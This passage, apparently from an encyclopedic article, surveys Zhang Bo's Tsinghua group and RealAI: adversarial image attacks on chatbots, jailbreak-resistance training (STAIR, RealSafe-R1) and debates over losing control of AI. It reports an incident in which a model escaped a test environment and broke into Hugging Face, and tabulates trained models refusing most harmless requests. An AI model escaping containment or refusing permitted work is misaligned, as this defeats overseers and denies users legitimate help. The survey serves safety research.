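The group's attacks clearly show that neural networks are fragile, but the argument that this fragility calls for symbols is weaker. No training set contains every possible picture with its correct label, so some altered pictures will be new to the network, and errors must be possible somewhere. This does not explain why changing the pixels of almost any photograph by a few brightness levels can cause an error. A fuller explanation is that tiny changes add up, which happens however clean the training data are.

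Symbols would not remove that problem by themselves, because the reasoning half of a dual-space system starts from whatever the perception half delivers. If the perception half mistakes a picture of the Alps for a dog, the reasoning half will work from that error. The emphasis on parts should make such attacks harder, because a program that looked for legs and a tail would not normally find them among mountains, and an attacker would have to fool several detectors in a consistent way. But the detectors would probably be neural networks as well, and adaptive attacks had already beaten a defence that relied on several networks disagreeing.

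Zhang and colleagues describe no experiment that settles whether symbolic knowledge helps a system resist attack. The two defences they give as examples, the denoiser and the diverse ensemble, contain no such knowledge. The studies that do add it measure accuracy or ease of explanation, not resistance to an attacker. The English version, *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Zhu and Su, 2023), adds references to adversarial training, which uses no symbols, and to the paper in which Tramèr and colleagues broke the diverse ensemble.

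The strength of the claim also varies within the article. The abstract describes combining the two traditions as the road that AI has to take, but the passage on defences calls it "an important route" to robustness. The single-space model is also a form of deep learning that absorbs knowledge as vectors, so the article leaves open the possibility that a machine might become robust without manipulating symbols. The article makes a reasonable case for putting more knowledge into networks, but it does not show that the knowledge must remain symbolic.

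### RealAI

The company RealAI (Ruilai Zhihui in Chinese) began within weeks of the institute. In a recruitment notice, RealAI (2025) gives July 2018 as its founding date and says that the institute supported its creation. *Beijing Youth Daily*, in a July 2026 item on Sina, also describes it as a start-up that grew out of the institute. The institute can hardly have developed the technology so soon, so the expertise must have come largely from people already at Tsinghua. One was RealAI's chief executive, Tian Tian, a former graduate student in the laboratory that Zhang and Zhu directed.

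In its recruitment notice, RealAI says it works on "safe, trustworthy, reliable and extensible" third-generation AI, borrowing the four adjectives, in the same order, from Zhang's 2020 article. Craft's *RealAI*, a business-data page, lists products for testing the security of AI systems and detecting fake content, and an "AI firewall", but also products for financial risk control and managing industrial equipment.

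The clearest link between Zhang's theory and a product is the New Generation of Safe, Reliable, and Controllable Artificial Intelligence Platform, which RealAI showed in 2021. A page published by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organization that grew out of an annual event in China, attributes the platform's theory to Zhang, its development mainly to RealAI and its technical support to Tsinghua. The promotional page calls the technology world-leading and reports its use in government, finance and critical infrastructure, but gives no test results.

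The listed functions are attack and defence, computation on private data, and deepfake detection. The first continues research that Zhu's group had been publishing since 2017. None requires a program to convert vectors into symbols or to reason with those symbols. This suggests that RealAI took its diagnosis and goals from Zhang, but its working methods from adversarial machine learning.

The company's commercial claims are also hard to check. Tian told Sun (2024) that RealAI had served more than 100 clients, and by May 2025 the recruitment notice gave the figure as several hundred, including ministries and state-owned enterprises. Its investors are firmer evidence that others took it seriously. *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing* (Notrice, 2024) named Beijing's AI industry fund among them. *AI安全技术公司瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (Ke Yang, July 2026) reported two further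 rounds worth several hundred million yuan in total.

### What Zhang said in public

Zhang repeated this diagnosis to a wider audience in an interview with Zhou Zhimin of the Shanghai news service Kankan. He said that researchers had begun to notice serious defects in deep learning around 2014. He described it as unsafe, easy to deceive and hard to transfer to new fields, and said the remedy was to bring in knowledge. The interview is undated, but Zhou asked about the 2020 World AI Conference, so it took place around July of that year.

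According to Kankan's introduction, Zhang considered robots ruling over people a remote worry but the risks of brain–computer interfaces immediate. The printed answers include only the point about brain–computer interfaces. Zhang distinguished accidents from deliberate misuse. He said that a chip that restores a patient's sight might also change the patient's personality, and that researchers must guard against this themselves. Someone might also deliberately build a chip that makes soldiers unafraid of death, which he said calls for legislation. The introduction also attributes to him a forecast that AI would struggle to advance beyond speech recognition, image recognition and Go, which language models soon proved wrong.

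By June 2021 Zhang's emphasis had moved to the safety of systems already in use. He told Cheng (2021), in *AI needs to be safe and controllable, experts say*, that "innovative development and safety governance are equally important", and that existing algorithms are "very fragile". He gave the example of self-driving cars, which cannot meet every possible situation during training, and said the same gaps leave a system open to attack. He also said deepfakes were already having a huge effect on society. His warnings were about failures and misuse of present-day AI, not about systems that pursue aims of their own.

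### Official language

China's leaders had called for safe and controllable AI before Zhang made any of these statements. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan for AI, best known abroad for its goal of making the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 (translation from VentureBeat's *Tsinghua University plans to open AI research center in China*). The State Council also undertook in the plan to ensure that AI develops in a safe, reliable and controllable way. Xi Jinping used the same three adjectives on 31 October 2018, at a Politburo study session on AI, and told officials to study and prevent potential risks. The scientist who lectured at that session was Gao Wen of Peking University, not Zhang. People's Daily still quoted Xi's remarks almost eight years later, in *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026).

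The phrase "safe and controllable" predates its use in AI. China's National Security Law of 2015 applies it to core network technology and important information systems, where it largely concerns security and dependence on foreign suppliers.

Zhang's technical argument predates his public statements on safety. He said in 2019 that Tsinghua researchers had been discussing the next stage of AI since 2014. In 2017, the year of the State Council's plan, he published an article on AI after deep learning. The plan's research priorities include new methods that combine data with knowledge. This is the closest match between his programme and an official text. He may have contributed to the plan, but many researchers shared the idea, and the State Council credited no individual scientist.

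A national expert committee issued governance principles for AI in June 2019, about five weeks after Zhang opened the centre for basic theory. Under the heading "safe and controllable", the committee asked for AI that is more transparent, explainable and robust. Those are Zhang's themes, but they were also widely used internationally, and the European Commission's expert group had published similar requirements that April. In October 2019 Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, listed the principles among the steps his ministry had taken in carrying out the 2017 plan, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿*.

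None of the three official texts names Zhang. He could still have given private advice, since Chinese policy documents rarely identify the scientists behind them, but the wording suggests that the slogan passed from the state to Zhang's circle. The four adjectives in the 2020 article do not include "controllable", and Zhang did not use the word when he called for "safe, reliable and credible" AI in speaking to Cheng in 2021. In Cheng's article, Tian, not Zhang, wanted applications to be controllable, "especially in core technologies". RealAI used the State Council's three adjectives for its 2021 platform, in the same order.

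## Language models and a wider safety debate, 2023 to 2026

A chatbot that accepts pictures contains a neural network that converts each picture into numbers for the language model. An attacker who fools that network can mislead the whole system. Zhu's group tried this in September 2023, soon after Google's chatbot Bard began accepting pictures.

In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 pictures from the 2017 contest that the group had won, and again changed each pixel by at most 16 levels out of 255. They could not see inside Bard, so they built their adversarial examples on public image models and relied on them to transfer. An attack counted as a success only if the chatbot misnamed the main object. Bard misnamed it in 22% of the altered pictures and in none of the originals. The same altered pictures misled Microsoft's Bing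 Chat in 26% of cases (it rejected another 30%), OpenAI's GPT-4V in 45% and Baidu's ERNIE Bot in 86%. Those products are now obsolete, but the test showed that chatbots had the same weakness as classifiers.

*MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a later, broader study, used 32 tasks to test the truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy of 21 models that handle both text and pictures. (The first author is Zhang Yichi of Tsinghua, not Zhang Bo.) When asked to describe simple objects, most models scored over 90% on the original pictures and below 20% on adversarial ones. Commercial models such as GPT-4V were more trustworthy overall than open ones. Zhang Yichi and colleagues attributed this partly to safety filters and partly to alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers and users intend.

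The researchers compared two models built on the same language model, Llama 2. MiniGPT-4 uses Llama 2 unchanged, while mPLUG-Owl2 uses a version trained further on pictures. The extra training improved the model's ability to interpret pictures but damaged its alignment. mPLUG-Owl2 identified risks in pictures with 81% accuracy, compared with 43% for MiniGPT-4, but it refused only 14.5% of harmful requests placed inside pictures, while MiniGPT-4 refused 79.5%.

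### Reasoning before answering

Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests at once. The habit can be shallow, and a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round safety training, often defeats it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, wanted the model to analyse a request before deciding whether to refuse. They trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2, as follows:

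1. GPT-4o, a larger model, rewrites answers to about 20,000 prompts as a series of titled reasoning steps and a final answer. Half of the prompts concern safety and half are ordinary requests. The small model trains on these answers to learn the format.
2. The small model then generates reasoning of its own. For each prompt it writes several possible steps, then several continuations, producing a tree whose branches end in final answers.
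3. The same model rates each final answer for helpfulness, H, and safety, S, on a scale from −1 to 1. The program computes a reward, R = S × H + 2S, and passes it back along the branch, so that every step gets a value based on the answers it led to.
4. The program finds pairs of steps that continue the same partial reasoning but differ clearly in value. It trains the model to make the better step more likely and the worse one less likely.
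5. The improved model builds new trees from another batch of prompts. The cycle runs three times, with jailbreak prompts added in the last two rounds.
6. A second model learns from the same trees to score unfinished reasoning. When a user asks a question, the system can then explore several lines of reasoning and keep the most promising.

The reward in step 3 equals S × (H + 2). Since H + 2 is always positive, any safe answer earns more than any unsafe one. Helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one. A polite refusal with S = 1 and H = −0.5 earns 1.5. Detailed instructions for a crime, with S = −1 and H = 1, earn −3, while a useless answer to the same request, with S = −1 and H = −1, earns −1.

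Step 4 minimizes

−log σ(β log[π(w) / π₀(w)] − β log[π(l) / π₀(l)])

where w is the better step and l the worse one. π is the probability that the current model gives a step, and π₀ is the probability before the round began. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly changes in probability count. With β at 1, the loss starts at 0.69. If the model doubles the probability of the better step and halves that of the worse, the loss falls to 0.22.

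The researchers tested the models on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, using two published jailbreak methods. STAIR training raised Llama's score from 0.41 to 0.88 out of 1, and to 0.94 when the model explored several lines of reasoning, level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 85.6% to 87.6%. Telling the original model to reason step by step gave a safety score of only 0.38, so the improvement came from the training. The trained model still failed to refuse about 30% of highly toxic requests from real conversations. Neither jailbreak method was designed to defeat STAIR, so the scores are not evidence of how it would fare against the kind of adaptive attack that had broken the group's image defences.

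Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) at Huawei offer some independent support in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* They compared 32 models and found that the three safest all had built-in reasoning. Those models differ from the rest in other ways too, so reasoning may not be the whole explanation. The team also found that distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, may weaken alignment.

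The group next worked on distilled models. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek rated the built-in safety of its open reasoning model as moderate. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) noticed that R1 often mentioned a danger in its reasoning and then complied anyway. They instructed it to refuse whenever it identified a clear risk, collected 15,000 examples of these refusals, and trained five smaller, distilled versions of R1 on them. The largest version's harmfulness score fell from 0.73 to 0.27 under one jailbreak method and from 0.61 to 0.10 under another. Its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems barely changed.

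The models also began to refuse harmless requests. The table gives the percentage of XSTest requests that each model answered in full. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Harmless, before | Harmless, after | Harmful, before | Harmful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 78.4 | 18.4 | 52.5 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 90.0 | 9.6 | 54.5 | 1.5 |
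| 8 | 90.8 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 10.5 |
| 14 | 94.0 | 74.8 | 68.5 | 9.0 |
| 32 | 94.0 | 79.2 | 69.0 | 15.5 |

Zhang Yichi and colleagues describe this as "a slight increase in refusals on safe inputs". That is wrong for the smaller models. The 7-billion-parameter version learned to refuse nearly everything in the test. The training data probably explains the refusals, because every prompt was harmful and every accepted answer was a refusal, whereas half of STAIR's prompts were ordinary requests.

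### A shield with a proof

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is the recent work closest to Zhang's idea of joining knowledge to learning, though it does not involve language models. It presents a shield for agents that learn by trial and error. An expert describes the physical system in formulas and proves which actions are safe. The shield then checks every action the agent proposes and replaces any it cannot show to be safe.

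Their simplest example is a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The agent may accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

where x is the train's position, v its speed, A its acceleration, B its braking rate and T the longest time until the next decision. The left side is the place where the train would stop if it accelerated for time T and then braked. At 20 metres per second, with A and B at 1 metre per second squared and T at one second, the train needs 241 metres.

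If the operator knows only that the brakes will deliver at least half that rate, a fixed shield must require 461.5 metres, which makes the train needlessly slow. The new shield reduces the distance to 265.5 metres if measurements during the journey show that the brakes deliver at least 0.9 of the full rate.

Measurements are noisy, so every such conclusion has a small chance of being wrong. The user sets a limit, ε, on the total risk, and each conclusion uses up part of it. The agent may choose which measurements to combine, but only before seeing their values, so that it cannot pick the ones that happen to permit faster driving. Feng and colleagues proved that the agent stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε if the formulas describe the environment correctly. In their case studies, shielded agents never crashed, while unshielded agents reached unsafe states during training and, in all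 but one environment, afterwards.

The shield combines human knowledge in symbolic form with a system that learns from data, much as Zhang proposed in 2020. However, its theory came mostly from Jonathan Laurent of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon, while Feng, at Tsinghua, did most of the case studies. The method also requires a mathematical definition of safety, which exists for a train that has to stop before a given point but not for a conversation that could be harmful.

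### The group and RealAI

Dong is now a principal investigator. Tsinghua University says that he has been an assistant professor at its College of AI since February 2025, that OpenAI used his attack research to evaluate the robustness of its o1 model, and that his reasoning method was applied to the alignment of DeepSeek-R1. RealSafe-R1 fits the claim about DeepSeek-R1, but Dong's own team did that work on smaller versions of the model, so it does not show that DeepSeek adopted the method. Deng Zhijie, once an undergraduate in the laboratory, listed Shanghai Jiao Tong University as his affiliation on the RealSafe-R1 paper.

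Dong's publication list includes five papers with Zhang Bo, dated 2016 to 2019. One used adversarial examples to help interpret neural networks, so the two men worked together directly on the central problem of Zhang's programme. Zhang is not an author of any paper listed from 2020 to 2025. Zhu's proportion of the papers has also fallen, from eight of the 18 listed for 2024 to three of the 12 for 2025. The list excludes work Zhu publishes without Dong, including research on generative models, which dates back at least to Triple-GAN in 2017.

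Dong has continued to work on alignment. He wrote the 2026 preprint *Alignment dynamics in LLM fine-tuning* with Huang Yuhan and Chen Huanran. *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of dangerous content that remains inside aligned models, cites the preprint.

RealAI has moved into language models alongside the university group. The Bard, MultiTrust, STAIR and RealSafe-R1 papers list it as an affiliation, and Zhu listed both Tsinghua and RealAI on STAIR. The company also continues its older business, including detecting AI face swaps, which Tian Tian described in a first-person article for People's Daily in November 2026 as one of the problems his team is working on.

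### Zhang's doubts in the light of 2026

Later results count against Zhang Bo's 2020 complaint that deep learning is hard to transfer to new fields. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, said in September 2026 that a general-purpose model had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad without special training. An international group of scientists wrote in April 2026 that AI systems finish in hours programming work that would take expert teams weeks, and can find security flaws in every major operating system and browser. Neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data achieved these results without the separate symbolic half of Zhang Bo's dual-space design.

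His claim that such systems are easy to deceive has held up much better. The same scientists described the safeguards in current models as "fragile and routinely bypassed". The models have become much more capable but are still fragile, so a successful attack can now do far more damage than making a classifier mistake a picture of the Alps for a dog.

His proposed remedy is harder to judge. Models that reason in words before answering work somewhat like the step-by-step inference of early AI, and STAIR suggests that such reasoning can make them safer. But the steps come from a trained network rather than a separate store of rules. This is closer to the single-space model, which Zhang also thought worth pursuing, than to a system with a symbolic half. Sina's popular article claims that his framework has deeply influenced today's large models, but gives no example. Although the article is good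 evidence of his reputation as a founder of Chinese AI, it is poor evidence of how anyone built the models.

### Loss of control

Zhang's warnings in 2020 and 2021 concerned unreliable systems and people who misuse them. Several other senior Chinese scientists have focused on the danger of humans losing control of AI. In October 2023 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in England with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Participants signed a statement that future systems may escape human control and that AI may threaten humanity's existence within decades. They called for governments to register the most capable models and for developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

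Zhang Hongjiang and Zeng Yi, then at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also signed. Zhang Bo is not among the eight signatories named in 清华AIR's announcement, but that list ends in an ellipsis, so he may have signed too. Institutional distance does not explain why the others are more prominent on this subject, since Yao headed the academic committee of Zhang Bo's institute and Zhang Hongjiang was a visiting professor at AIR.

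The dialogues have given Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin an international role in the politics of AI risk. The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, produced the assessment of AI's programming skills and weak safeguards described above. According to 清华AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the meeting's statement dealt mainly with cyberattacks and biological weapons and mentioned loss of control as a wider risk.

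Zhang Hongjiang has put the danger more starkly, telling Cheng Cheng of Yicai (2026), in *专访张宏江*, that national interests should give way when humanity's survival is at stake and that far too little is spent on safety research. He was especially worried by an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He was frightened that the model caused damage while carrying out a task, even though nobody had designed it to do harm.

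Zeng now holds a chair at Renmin University and heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In July 2026 he told the World Peace Forum that the risk of AI replacing humanity and causing its extinction has always existed. He added, according to the report carried by Sina, that nobody will ever build an AI that is mathematically safe. The proof by Feng and colleagues does not contradict this, because it covers only dangers that an expert has already written into the model of the environment.

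Zhang Bo can be seen as differing from these men in that he works on the robustness their proposals depend on. A refusal, a monitor or a shutdown rule protects nobody if an attacker can easily get round it, and the signatories of 2023 themselves asked for systems that withstand malicious attacks and rare failures. On this view, the group's work on adversarial examples and jailbreaks was always safety research, and the poor state of safeguards in 2026 shows that much of it remains to be done.

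The other view is that robustness leaves out the central problem, a system that reliably pursues an aim nobody wanted. The signatories listed alignment, robustness and human control as separate requirements. A robust model with a bad aim would pursue it just as steadily under attack. The Hugging Face incident supports this view, because in Zhang Hongjiang's account no one had tricked the model with an altered input. None of MultiTrust's five categories covers such behaviour, and *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the same five in its expanded version of the benchmark.

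Robustness therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for controlling a powerful system. Some of Zhang's academic descendants have begun to work on the other requirements. *DeceptionBench*, which Dong published with Huang Yao and others in 2025, tests whether language models deceive people in realistic situations. Zhang Hongjiang and other scientists had included deception among five "red lines" for AI at the Beijing dialogue in 2024.
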